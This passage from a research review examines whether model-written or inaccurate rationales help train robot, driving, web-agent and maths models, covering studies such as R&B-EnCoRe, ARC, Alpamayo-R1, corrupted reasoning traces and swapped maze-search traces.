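Their final design avoids this by training the model on the text but skipping the text in use, while a separate component produces the motion. This version did improve with more data. It reached 53.2 percent on VLABench, compared with 40.9 percent for a version that never trained on the text. On real robots it scored 55 percent overall, about level with the 53 percent of π0.5, a strong existing model. It did better than π0.5 (42 to 31 percent) when the instruction described an object indirectly, for example as the one that is not a fruit.

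### Keeping the text that predicts the action

In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026) let the model choose the useful labels instead of choosing them by hand. Their method, R&B-EnCoRe, starts with several kinds of text for each recorded moment, such as a plan, a list of visible objects, the next movement and an explanation of that movement. It drops some of these at random to make many versions of the text.

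One model then learns two jobs from these versions. Let *C* be the task and the camera image, *A* the recorded action and *Z* a text. As a student, the model learns to write the text and then the action, with probability *p*(*Z*, *A* | *C*). As a narrator, it learns to write the text with the action in view, with probability *q*(*Z* | *C*, *A*). The narrator proposes several texts for each recorded action, and each one gets a weight:

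*w*(*Z*) = *p*(*Z*, *A* | *C*) / *q*(*Z* | *C*, *A*) = *p*(*Z* | *C*) · *p*(*A* | *C*, *Z*) / *q*(*Z* | *C*, *A*)

The software picks one text at random, in proportion to the weights, and a new student trains on the texts it picked.

In this made-up case, the recorded action moves the arm left toward a cup:

| Text | Student's probability of the text | Probability of the action after it | Narrator's probability of the text | Weight |
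| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The cup is on the left" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| "There is a plate on the table" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| "Go left, around the spill" | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

A filter based only on the probability of the action would keep the text about the spill. R&B-EnCoRe picks that text only about 14 percent of the time, because a student model without access to the action would rarely write it. This selection method corrects for the mismatch that hurt Lee and colleagues' student models in mathematics.

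The weight doesn't depend on whether a text is true. If the student often writes that there is a cup on the left and the arm usually goes left afterward, that text gets a high weight even if there is no cup there.

On LIBERO-90, a student without text succeeded 75.9 percent of the time, compared with 78.6 percent for one with all kinds of text and 79.5 percent for one with the selected text. Selection raised the success rate only slightly, but it halved the length of the text. The method tended to keep short statements of the movement and the subtask rather than the longer versions that explained them. The Xiaomi team similarly found that movements helped more than reasoning.

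Ganai and colleagues also tried the method on lists of visible objects alone. Listing every object barely raised the success rate, to 76.1 percent, while selected lists raised it to 80.3 percent. The share of lists that named only task-relevant objects rose from almost zero to 25 percent.

The difference was larger on a real robot arm, where each model had 117 trials and acted without writing any text. The success rate was 53 percent after training without text, 63 percent after training on all of the text, and 80 percent after training on the selected text. When the target was a new kind of object, training on all of the text did slightly worse than training on none (36 percent versus 44 percent), while training on the selected text reached 74 percent. Irrelevant text may do little harm in familiar scenes but draw the robot's attention to the wrong things in new ones.

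The selection is loose. In a navigation test for walking and wheeled robots, the team added subjective descriptions of the weather, which should be useless for choosing a path. The method dropped these more often than any other kind of text, but they still appeared in about 37 percent of the selected examples. Even so, the selected text doubled the navigation score, from 19.6 to 39.4 on a scale where 100 matches an expert's path.

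### Tying the reason to its effect

These results could mean that reasons add little for robots, or that the reasons in these datasets were poor. *ARC* (Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reasons were poor. The team trained π0.5 on older kinds of text and found that the part of the model that produces motion gave most of its attention to the camera image and very little to the words. Plans and object lists mostly repeat what is in the image and instruction, so the model can ignore them. The team accept that attention suggests, but does not prove, what the model relies on.

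Their own labels connect an action to the change it should bring about. Each label covers the current state, why it matters, what could follow from it, the effect to aim for, the action, what to avoid, and whether the task is complete. In one recording, a robot puts a marker in a pot. According to an early label, the marker stands upright, apart from the pot, and the robot has not touched it, so the gripper should approach carefully to grasp the marker without tipping it over. A later label, for when the robot holds the marker in front of the pot, includes a warning that letting go too early could make the marker hit the rim.

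Gemini 2.5 Pro writes an account of the whole recording. GPT-5.5 uses that account to write a label for each of about 16 selected frames per recording, so an early label could include information from later events. In the marker example, the labels mostly describe what is visible at the time. They give good reasons for the movement, but the operator may just have been reaching for the marker without thinking about tipping it.

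Even with these labels, π0.5 initially changed its actions very little when the text contradicted the scene. The team therefore replaced about 5 percent of the labels with ones that contradicted the recorded action, and penalized the model when it still stayed close to that action. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a robot model with a larger language component, didn't need this extra training.

On RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, ARC raised π0.5's success rate from 15.2 to 45.1 percent with vague instructions and from 28.1 to 45.0 percent with specific ones. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy rose from 20.6 to 44.9 percent with vague instructions and from 39.7 to 51.2 percent with specific ones. On real-robot tasks that the team designed to require reasoning, π0.5 gained 82.2 percentage points, so without ARC it must have failed at least four-fifths of the time.

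However, a separate 35-billion-parameter model writes these robots' reasons from their camera images as they work, because the robots' own language components did this less reliably. The unmodified models received only the instruction, so the gain combines training on the labels with help from the separate model, which can interpret vague instructions and keep track of what remains to be done. That help probably explains why vague instructions worked as well as specific ones for π0.5. But clearer instructions alone don't account for the gain, since the unmodified π0.5 reached only 28.1 percent with specific ones.

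ARC is good evidence that a robot can learn to use reasons about effects, but weaker evidence that learning to *write* them improves the robot's performance, which is what Zawalski and colleagues had tested.

### Explanations for driving

Researchers working on self-driving cars distinguished early on between explaining a controller and making its behavior sound reasonable. In a 2018 paper on textual explanations for self-driving vehicles, Kim and colleagues trained a controller that drives from camera images and gives some parts of each image more weight than others. They tied one text model to those parts so that it would write about what the controller used, and called its output "introspective explanation." If a text model lacked this tie, they called its output "rationalization."

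Both models learned from BDD-X, a dataset in which people explain the behavior of human drivers, so even the introspective model learned its wording from onlookers. It was linked to the controller through the parts of the scene it attended to. These are some evidence of what influenced the controller, but they do not guarantee that the explanation is right.

Later datasets contain far more text, and language models wrote much of it. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA about a driving model of the same name, describes three faults in such labels:

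- **Vague behavior.** A label says that the driver should be cautious, which fits almost any path the car might take.
- **Superficial reasons.** A label mentions sunny weather or a wide road, although neither affected what the car did.
- **Causes from the future.** The labeler watches the whole video and explains the car's braking by something that only comes into view later.

The last fault is the same leak as in the computer-use recordings whose narrators saw the next screen.

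### Labeling one scene

NVIDIA's labeling procedure deals with each fault in turn. Suppose a car is following a van toward a junction where the traffic light is red. The van starts to brake, the car slows down too, and three seconds later a pedestrian steps onto the crossing.

1. **Choosing the moment.** NVIDIA keeps only clips in which the driver makes a clear decision. Here the key moment is half a second before the car begins to slow.
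2. **Listing possible causes.** A person watches only the two seconds before that moment and notes what could affect the driver, such as the braking van and the red light. The pedestrian has not appeared yet, so the list cannot include one.
3. **Naming the decision.** The labeler now sees the next six seconds, discards the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe, and picks the first decision from a fixed list. The list has seven options for speed and eight for steering, and the labeler may pick at most one of each. "Be cautious" is not an option. Here the choice is to follow the vehicle ahead at a safe distance.
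4. **Writing the reason.** The text may use only causes from the list made in step 2. A further rule prefers the most immediate cause, so the label says that the car slows because the van ahead is braking, and leaves out the red light.
5. **Checking.** Another labeler reviews the result, and experienced auditors check 10 to 20 percent of all labels again.

This keeps the pedestrian out of the explanation, but it can't show that the driver was reacting to the van. The driver may have seen the red light first and would have braked even if the road had been empty. The rule about immediate causes makes labels consistent by fixing in advance how such cases are labeled.

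The procedure helps even less in the earlier example, where a car with no van in front slows at a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. The labeler has to choose between stopping for the light and yielding to the pedestrian as the reason, and the procedure provides no second situation to distinguish the two.

People verify only about a tenth of the labels. Models such as GPT-5 write the rest, with instructions to find causes in the first two seconds of video and use the later video only to identify the decision. If the model receives both parts together, keeping later events out of the causes depends on how well it follows the instructions, and Peng and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it follows them reliably.

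NVIDIA checked label quality by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. Its answers agreed with human judgments 92 percent of the time. In this evaluation, the structured labels scored 132.8 percent higher on causal relationships than free-form ones. This suggests that the labels' logic is sound, but GPT-5 and the human judges assessed only a recording, so they could agree on a cause that the driver never considered.

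### How much does the driving improve?

NVIDIA fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same clips in three ways. One copy learned only the path the car took, another also learned short descriptions of the action, such as "gentle decelerate", and the last learned the full reasons. Each model then predicted six possible paths for the next six seconds. The score is the average distance, in meters, between the driver's real path and the closest of the six, so lower is better:

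| Test and model size | Path only | With action descriptions | With reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult scenes, route given, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |
| Ordinary test clips, route given, 0.5 billion | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Ordinary test clips, no route, 0.5 billion | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary test clips, no route, 3 billion | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |

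Training with reasons gave the best score every time. On difficult scenes it reduced the error by about 13 percent, but training with action descriptions alone achieved half of that reduction. For the larger model, action descriptions alone achieved about 70 percent of the gain. Much of the improvement again came from stating the next movement, although the reasons contributed more here than in the Xiaomi team's experiments with robot arms.

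The score also has a weakness, because it counts only the best of six attempted paths. As with He and colleagues' web agents, reasons might make the paths more varied, which would improve the best one without improving the typical one.

NVIDIA avoided this problem by testing Alpamayo-R1 in control of a simulated car, which follows a single path, in 75 difficult scenes. It left the road 35 percent less often than a model trained on paths alone and had 25 percent fewer close encounters with other road users. With so few scenes, these percentages could reflect only a few events, but they suggest that the scoring method doesn't fully explain the gain.

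These results support training with reasons over training without them. But none of the comparisons includes a student trained on the older, free-form labels, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from fixing the three faults. After this training, Alpamayo-R1 may still not drive according to the reasons it writes, a separate problem that NVIDIA addressed with further training.

Ganai and colleagues tested the value of better driving text more directly by applying R&B-EnCoRe to existing reasoning for nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Training on all of the text reduced collisions compared with training on none, but moved the planned path slightly further from the real one. Removing the text that did not help predict the driver's path lowered the average path error from 0.73 to 0.68 meters and the collision rate from 0.38 to 0.30 percent. This required no new information about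 why the drivers acted as they did.

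## Can an inaccurate explanation still teach?

Robots and driving models can improve by training on reasons that nobody has checked with the people in the recordings, so perhaps false reasons can help too. Suppose a programmer restarts a server before every update, purely out of habit. A narrator sees the commands and writes, "The server may still be using the old settings, so I'll restart it first."

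The programmer had no such thought, but the sentence could still help a student. It mentions the settings, which may matter later and which the commands alone don't reveal. It divides the job into clearing out the old settings and installing the update. Writing the sentence gives the student more computation before it acts, although Chen and colleagues' robot model got worse when it produced meaningless filler instead of reasoning. The sentence also gives a good reason for restarting, even if the programmer didn't have that reason.

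### Useful fictions

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that people do something similar with their own behavior and that it usually serves them well. People who rationalize start from an action and make up the beliefs and desires that would have justified it, which reverses the rational process of working out what to do from existing beliefs and desires. They often go on to adopt the beliefs and desires they made up. In one experiment that Cushman cites, people who wrongly thought they had chosen Greece over Thailand for a vacation came to like Greece more.

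Cushman points out that much of our behavior comes from instincts, habits and social norms. Evolution, experience and culture have shaped these, so they usually produce sensible actions without reasoning. The beliefs that would have justified a sensible action are often true even though they didn't cause it, and a person who adopts them can use them in new situations.

Pregnant women in Fiji, for example, avoid certain kinds of seafood because of a taboo. Most of these kinds are toxic, though few of the women know it. If a woman decides that she avoids a fish because it is dangerous, she is wrong about her motive, but the fish probably is dangerous, and she may also conclude that she shouldn't feed it to a baby. Sometimes the fish will be safe, because the taboo also covers a few harmless relatives of the toxic species.

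Many beliefs could justify the same action. Someone who recoils from a snake might conclude that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows. Cushman uses Bayes' rule to choose between such beliefs. Both would explain the recoil, but the second is far less probable to begin with. A rationalization's useful content therefore comes partly from the action and partly from what the person already knew.

Cushman extends the argument to explanations of other people's actions. A woman who sees her neighbors avoid shellfish may infer that they think it is dangerous, and start to believe it herself, even though they are only following a custom. With language models, the narrator makes the inference and the student trained on its explanations adopts the conclusion.

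The argument holds only if the action is good. In Cushman's counterexample, someone who wants cookies from the kitchen walks into the living room by mistake, then decides that the cookies must be there. Recordings of agents contain many such mistakes, which is why He and colleagues filtered the steps in WebSTAR before training.

*Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), one of several replies published alongside Cushman's article, accepts that rationalizing may give people access to intuitions they could not otherwise use, but denies that it is mostly right on average. Whether rationalizing helps depends on the domain. The same is probably true of narrators, which have a lot of information about shopping but, judging by Gross and Spieker's tests, can be barely better than chance at a factory schedule.

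Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020), in *The rationale of rationalization*, broadly agree with Cushman that rationalization is a useful fiction, but find it unclear whether he regards beliefs and desires themselves as fictions. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, considers the evidence that people rationalize overstated. That objection matters less for language models, which will write a reason whenever prompted for one.

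### Early experiments with explanations

The first machine-learning experiments on this question mostly used true explanations. In *Distilling Step-by-Step* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues had PaLM, a large language model from Google, write rationales for questions from several datasets. They then trained small models to produce the answer and the rationale as two separate tasks, so that the models could later give the answer alone. Small models trained only on the answers needed more data to do as well.

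Lampinen and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a simulated world to find the object that differed from the others. The simulation program wrote explanations, such as that an object was the only red one. The agents learned to predict this text as well as to act. They learned much better than agents trained without explanations, and irrelevant explanations did not give the same benefit.

In another of their experiments, the odd object differed in color, shape and texture at once, so an agent could succeed in training by attending to any of the three. When the researchers later separated the features, the agents tended to follow the one their explanations had named. This matters for narrations because the records are often ambiguous in the same way. In the earlier junction example, a student that reads only about the red light may learn to ignore pedestrians.

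Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found similar effects in agents that only imitated recordings of an expert. The explanations again came from the simulation, and the control agents imitated the same kind of recordings without explanations.

In *Thought Cloning* (2023), Hu and Clune recorded a program solving tasks in a small grid world and translated its internal plans into sentences. The sentences therefore matched the program's actual plans, which is rare in this field. A model trained on both the sentences and the actions learned faster, and did better on unfamiliar tasks, than one trained only on the actions. But since the sentences were accurate, we can't tell from this comparison whether inaccurate ones would have worked.

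### Damaging good reasoning on purpose

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, started with 4,618 correct solutions that a reasoning model had written for math problems. They damaged the solutions in various ways and trained a copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. For one comparison, they used the same number of solutions that had reached a wrong answer. These are the students' average scores on four mathematics tests:

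| Training text | Score |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70 percent of digits randomized | 62.0% |
| All digits randomized | 2.7% |
| 67 percent of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| 67 percent of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| 67 percent of steps replaced with steps from other problems | 52.0% |
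| All steps replaced | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The students' writing supports the claim about structure. After training on fully shuffled steps, a student often began with "Alternatively" or "Wait" before there was anything to reconsider.

The second half of the claim is too strong. A step taken from another problem was correct there, but inserting it changes the solution's content as well as its structure. When only a third of the steps were shuffled, deleted or replaced, the student lost 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as it lost with wrong answers or random digits. Two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so differences this small may be noise.

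Content clearly matters when every digit is random. The sudden collapse between 70 and 100 percent has a likely explanation. Suppose the software replaces each digit, with probability *c*, by a random digit from 0 to 9. The correct digit then still appears with probability

(1 − *c*) + *c*/10

and each wrong digit appears with probability *c*/10. For *c* = 0.7, that is 0.37 for the correct digit and 0.07 for each of the others. A student that can do arithmetic will notice that the correct digit is still the most common one. For *c* = 1, all ten digits have a probability of 0.1, and the student learns that numbers in a solution are arbitrary.

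If this is right, students can tolerate a lot of random error but should do worse with errors that all point the same way.

### Errors that repeat

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, planted more systematic errors in solutions to grade-school word problems. In one version, a solution that should divide by 2 multiplies by 2 instead, and software recalculates the later steps. The student was OLMo-2-1B, a very small model. As the share of damaged solutions rose from zero to 100 percent, the student's average accuracy fell from 43.6 to 13.8 percent.

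Accuracy fell more slowly with random numbers as the planted errors than with the other five kinds of error, such as a wrong operation or a missing step. This fits the explanation for the digits, although the small student model may also have been easier to mislead than Li and colleagues' much larger one. An error in the first equation did more harm than one in the last.

Misra and colleagues also tested errors in the reasoning and in the answer separately. Accuracy fell most when correct reasoning was followed by a wrong answer. It fell least, but still fell, when wrong reasoning was followed by the correct answer. This second case resembles a narration of a skilled actor, where the action is good and only the reason may be wrong.

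### What the student already knows

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found much less harm from wrong solutions. They had a model attempt each of 3,000 math problems 16 times, then trained some student models on the 22,222 correct attempts and others on the 25,778 wrong ones. On math tests, the students trained on wrong attempts were 97.7 percent as accurate as those trained on correct ones, and their improvement over the untrained models was 94.7 percent as large.

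Those students also got better at the problems whose wrong solutions they had studied. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1 percent of its training problems before training, 34.6 percent after training on wrong attempts, and 36.4 percent after training on correct ones. If it had mainly memorized the wrong solutions, its accuracy should have fallen. Yu and colleagues think that students mostly learn how to organize knowledge they already have into long, step-by-step reasoning. However, wrong attempts come disproportionately from harder problems, and training on harder problems may have partly compensated for the errors in those attempts.

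Accuracy matters more when the student lacks the skill. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Their models could solve hardly any of these puzzles at first. They solved 34 to 38 percent after training on correct reasoning, and 16 to 21 percent after training on reasoning that missed the target. The wrong attempts still helped, probably because many of their steps were valid, but only about half as much.

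Chandra and colleagues also found that models can learn more from model-written reasoning than from correct human solutions. On competition mathematics, two small models reached 23 percent after training on model-written text, compared with 17 and 19 percent after training on human solutions. Having a language model paraphrase the human solutions also improved results. A student model apparently learns more easily from text that resembles its own writing. Some of the benefit of a narrator's rationales may therefore come from their familiar wording, whether or not the reasons are true.

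A correct answer doesn't guarantee good training text either, as with Lee and colleagues' answer-conditioned reasoning. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) describes correct solutions that become more useful without the text the model wrote after reaching its conclusion.

### Reasoning about the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and gave each problem the reasoning for a different problem. Their actor was A*, a standard program for finding the shortest path through a maze. At each point, A* continues from the cell *n* with the lowest value of

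*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is an estimate of the number still to go. The program prints each cell that it considers or finishes with, so its trace (the written record of the search) is a faithful account of how it found the path.

One group of students learned to write the trace and then the path. Another group trained on the same mazes and paths, but with the traces shuffled between mazes, so a student might see a maze, then a search through an unrelated maze, then the correct path for the first one. The control group learned only the paths.

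The researchers trained a small network from scratch on 500,000 mazes, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model that could already read, on 50,000. These are the percentages of test mazes for which each student found a valid path:

| Student and test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch, familiar type | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| From scratch, long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
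| From scratch, caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, familiar type | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

For the network trained from scratch, swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones and far better than none. When it was trained and tested on a different type of maze, swapped traces did much better than correct ones, at 89.1 percent against 56.2. The network's own traces were never valid for the maze it was solving, so their content can't have guided it to the path. The extra computation may have helped, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

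Mixing the two kinds of trace was worse than using either one throughout. In a smaller experiment, accuracy was 64.7 percent with a quarter of the traces swapped and 60.0 percent with three-quarters swapped, but it rose again when all were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. Perhaps a student can learn to ignore the traces' content if all of them are irrelevant, but not if only some are and it can't distinguish those from the rest.

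The paper describes the results for Qwen3-8B as largely consistent with this, but the scores in its table seem to contradict it. The student trained on swapped traces did worse than the one trained on paths alone on four of the five types of maze. On the fifth, neither student solved even 1 percent. Training on correct traces raised Qwen's score on long corridors by 21 points. Training on swapped traces produced much better results than Qwen achieved without this training, but so did training on paths alone.

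The students that learn from narrations are nearly always pretrained, so the Qwen results are more relevant. They also agree with the results of Li and colleagues, whose pretrained student fell below its starting level when every step came from another problem. *Position* (2025), from the same research group as the maze study, criticizes the assumption that the text before an answer must be correct or readable for the answer to be right. The experiments on models trained from scratch support that criticism, but they don't justify giving a pretrained model irrelevant reasons.

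### Using a rationale only as a hint

A developer who doubts a rationale can use it without training the student to write it. One way is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This fails on very hard problems, because if every attempt is wrong, the model has nothing to learn from. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, use rationales to get past this point:

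1. The model attempts each problem without help.
2. If every attempt fails, the software reveals the first part of a reference solution the next time the problem comes up. It reveals more after each further failure and takes some away after a success.
3. The model makes new attempts with the hint in view. The software keeps one only if it scores higher than all the unaided attempts.
4. The model trains on the attempts that survive, with the hint removed from the prompt.

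The student therefore imitates its own successful solution and never the text of the rationale. Let *p* be the chance that an unaided attempt succeeds and *s* the chance that an attempt with a hint succeeds. With *K* unaided attempts and *K*_g with hints, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* · (1 − *s*)^*K*_g

In a made-up example, the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time alone and 30 percent of the time with a hint. Eight unaided attempts have about an 8 percent chance of producing at least one success. Four unaided attempts and four with hints raise this to 77 percent. An inaccurate hint can therefore help, as long as it makes success more likely.

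Phan and colleagues tested bad hints in a simulation. Each hard problem required four difficult decisions, and the reference solution was always wrong about three of the eight types of decision. Reinforcement learning without hints solved none of the hard test problems. Training directly on the reference solutions solved 12.8 percent of them, and the new method solved 99.5 percent.

The 12.8 percent shows how much harm repeated errors can do. The reference was right about five of the eight types, but a student that copies it solves only problems in which all four decisions are of those types. If the types occur independently, the student solves (5/8)⁴, or about 15 percent, of problems. When the researchers removed the rule that an attempt with a hint must beat the unaided ones, the new method did no better than direct training, so its advantage depended on that check.

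Showing the full solution every time also failed. The model learned to copy the answer from the hint, and its accuracy fell to 1 percent, the level of chance, once the hint was removed.

The hint method also worked on real problems, where the reference solutions were presumably much better. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8 percent on four mathematics tests after training with the method, compared with 19.7 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model that reads images scored 73.7 percent on one set of visual math problems with the method, compared with 64.1 percent after fine-tuning on written reasoning.

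Reinforcement learning can repair a student that has trained on bad text. When Misra and colleagues applied it to their damaged students, average accuracy returned to about 60 percent at every level of damage. A student prepared with eight short examples containing false sums, such as "655 + 115 = 26", reached 69.3 percent after reinforcement learning, compared with 35.0 percent for reinforcement learning without any examples. The false sums can't have taught the student arithmetic, so the examples must have taught it the format, and the rest of the improvement came from the rewards.

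All of this requires a reliable way to check results. A developer can check whether a program passes its tests or an agent finishes its task. With a shopper, the developer can only check whether the student predicts the recorded click, and a false reason can easily lead to the right click.

### Which errors are harmless?

Random slips and wrong final answers do little harm when the student already has most of the skill it needs. Other errors may do no lasting harm if later training rewards only correct results. Errors that recur in the same direction are much more dangerous, and so are steps that don't belong to the problem. A narrator's errors are likely to recur because it tends to write the typical reason every time, as GPT-4 did with the rescue agents.

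Nearly all of this damage made the text false about the problem. The sentence about the server is false only about the programmer, since old settings are a good reason to restart. None of these experiments tests that kind of error on its own. Cushman's argument suggests that it should do fairly little harm if the action was good.

But as with *CoT-Factory*, a student's success doesn't show whether an explanation was true of the actor. The maze experiment shows this unusually clearly, because the researchers knew exactly how A* had found each path, yet the students trained from scratch did about as well when the search they were given came from a different maze.

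A useful reason and a true one can lead to different actions when circumstances change. Suppose the next update comes when the server already has the latest settings. The programmer restarts it anyway, out of habit, while a student that learned the narrator's reason leaves it running. The student's decision is better if the developer wanted a good administrator, but wrong if the developer wanted to predict the programmer's actions.

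## Do narrations help when they are retrieved as examples?

Retrieval could also give a student the narrator's sentence about old settings, without any training. Whenever the student has to install an update, its prompt would include this sentence alongside the programmer's commands.

One advantage of retrieving narrations is that mistakes are easier to fix. A developer who sees the student restart a server for no good reason can find the sentence responsible in its prompt and delete it, whereas a student trained on that sentence would need more training. The drawback is that with only a few examples in the prompt, one wrong reason can directly change the next action. A student trained on thousands of rationales can average out random mistakes, as Li and colleagues' student apparently did with random digits.

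### Removing only the explanation

The simplest test is to compare results from the same examples with and without explanations. Early results were mixed. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, gave four language models example questions and answers about short texts, with and without correct explanations. When OpenAI's InstructGPT explained before answering, its accuracy on simple made-up puzzles rose from 54.8 to 58.5 percent, but its accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 56.8 to 41.8 percent. Only text-davinci-002, the best of the four models, improved a lot on all three datasets. Its accuracy on the puzzles, for example, rose from 72.0 to 86.9 percent.

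The models' own explanations were unreliable. When InstructGPT answered a puzzle and explained afterward, 95 percent of its explanations supported its answer, but only 52 percent were true to the text. False explanations usually came with wrong answers, so Ye and Durrett could use them to spot mistakes.

*CAAP* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) tested model-written reasons for human actions. One person recorded 97 demonstrations of small browser tasks, such as choosing a name from a list, and GPT-4 wrote a reason for each action. GPT-4 then did the tasks itself, with up to five demonstrations in its prompt. It succeeded 84.5 percent of the time without demonstrations, 91.0 percent with the actions alone, and 94.5 percent with both actions and reasons. The prompt for writing the reasons included a warning that those already written for earlier steps "may not accurately describe the reasoning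 used by the expert".

Some of the 3.5-point gain probably comes from descriptions of the screen rather than from reasons for the actions. The demonstrations listed the person's actions but didn't show the screens, so Kim and colleagues told the narrator to describe the screen and what changed after each action. In one example, the text for a click on a drop-down menu includes the names that appeared and the fact that the open menu hid the "Submit" button. A student can use these details regardless of what the person was thinking.

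Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, avoid this problem because their examples include the screens. For each task, their software searches YouTube for tutorials and infers the clicks and typing from up to three of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash then writes the reasoning for each step. These are the success rates on OSWorld's desktop tasks, in percent:

| Examples in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI o3 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
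| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.0 | 21.8 | 43.9 |
| Screens | 18.4 | 21.8 | 43.9 |
| Screens and actions | 20.1 | 23.0 | 44.4 |
| Screens, actions and reasons | 22.0 | 24.3 | 45.5 |

The reasons added between 1.1 and 1.9 points, more than half of the total benefit for each model. Each of these gains amounts to only a few tasks, but the reasons helped every model.

The examples have to be relevant and accurate to help. With randomly chosen tutorials, o3's score stayed at 21.8 percent. When Song and colleagues used an older labeling method that got about 72 percent of actions right instead of 92 percent, the examples lowered o3's score to 21.1 percent and Claude's to 43.4 percent. *Rationale-Grounded In-Context Learning for Time Series Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also reports lower scores with randomly chosen rationales. Adding the correct answers to the rationales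 did not help in that study, perhaps because the model copies an answer instead of reasoning.

### Predicting what a person will say

Retrieved reasons can also help a model imitate a particular person. In *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025) put eight of a person's earlier survey answers or film ratings in the prompt, each with a reason made up by a language model. One man had said he was somewhat dissatisfied with his job. The model's reason was paperwork, too little social contact, a lack of independence or a dull routine, depending on which psychological theory it had to use. Joshi and colleagues accept that such reasons may not be the true ones, but they report that including them predicted the person's other answers better than using the earlier answers alone. In a small pilot, the made-up reasons did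 almost as well as reasons written by people.

A survey question has only a few possible answers. Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Recon*, try to predict what someone will say next in a conversation, where the possibilities are endless. They argue that many after-the-fact reasons are too vague to help. Suppose someone in a café orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" fits the order, but thirst would more naturally lead to water. "I like orange juice" leads to the order that the person actually placed. The team therefore prefer reasons from which a model can work out the action, a test known as *action reconstruction*:

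1. The narrator sees a conversation and the person's real next remark. It writes four possible lines of thought that lead to the remark, with instructions not to quote or hint at it.
2. A second model sees the conversation and one of the four reasons, with the real remark hidden, and writes what the person would say.
3. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores how closely each reconstructed remark matches the real one in style, intent and values.
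4. The reason that produced the closest match goes into the store.

In symbols, if *c* is the conversation, *a* the real remark and *r*ᵢ one of the reasons, the method keeps

*r*\* = arg max over *i* of *S*(*M*(*c*, *r*ᵢ), *a*)

where *M* writes the reconstruction and *S* is the judge's score. This resembles simulatability gain, except that the reader predicts the action that the narrator has just explained instead of a new one.

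To predict a new remark, software retrieves the eight most similar moments from the same person's past. The student model reads them with their reasons, then writes its own thought and remark. Zhu and colleagues tested this on two people in each of four domains: US Supreme Court hearings (Antonin Scalia and William Brennan), Prime Minister's Questions in the British Parliament (Tony Blair and David Cameron), podcasts (Lex Fridman and Tim Ferriss), and a Reddit forum where users judge strangers' disputes.

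The comparison student received the same eight examples, each with one ordinary after-the-fact reason similar to those Lu and colleagues used for shoppers. The judge then decided which student's remark was closer to the real one. Excluding ties, Recon won 54.7 percent of comparisons when Qwen3-8B wrote both the reasons and the remarks, and 53.5 percent when GPT-5-mini wrote them.

The effect is smaller than it may sound because ties were very common. The results for each person imply that Recon won about 28 percent of the 4,085 comparisons with Qwen3-8B, lost 23 percent and tied the rest.

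Gemini also chose the reasons and judged the results, so part of the advantage could reflect its own preferences. When GPT-5.6 Terra judged the final remarks, Recon's win rate was 52.1 percent, and its advantage was clear only for the Supreme Court. Two people compared 100 pairs of remarks and favored Recon in 60.7 percent of the cases where they chose a winner, though this is a small sample.

In the Supreme Court results, Recon beat ordinary reasons 61.3 percent of the time and examples with no reasons 62.7 percent of the time. These figures are so close that the ordinary reasons may have added almost nothing to the examples. When the examples and reasons came from a different person, Recon's win rate fell to 49.0 percent, so the selected reasons seem to contain something specific to the person, beyond being better written.

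### Training the narrator to be useful

Zhu and colleagues also trained narrators, but only on Prime Minister's Questions. They used the reconstruction score as the reward and penalized repeating the remark. The trained Qwen3-4B narrator's reasons beat the ordinary reasons from the untrained model 70.0 percent of the time. In one case, the trained narrator's reason correctly described the prime minister as attacking the opposition, while the ordinary reason described him as defending himself.

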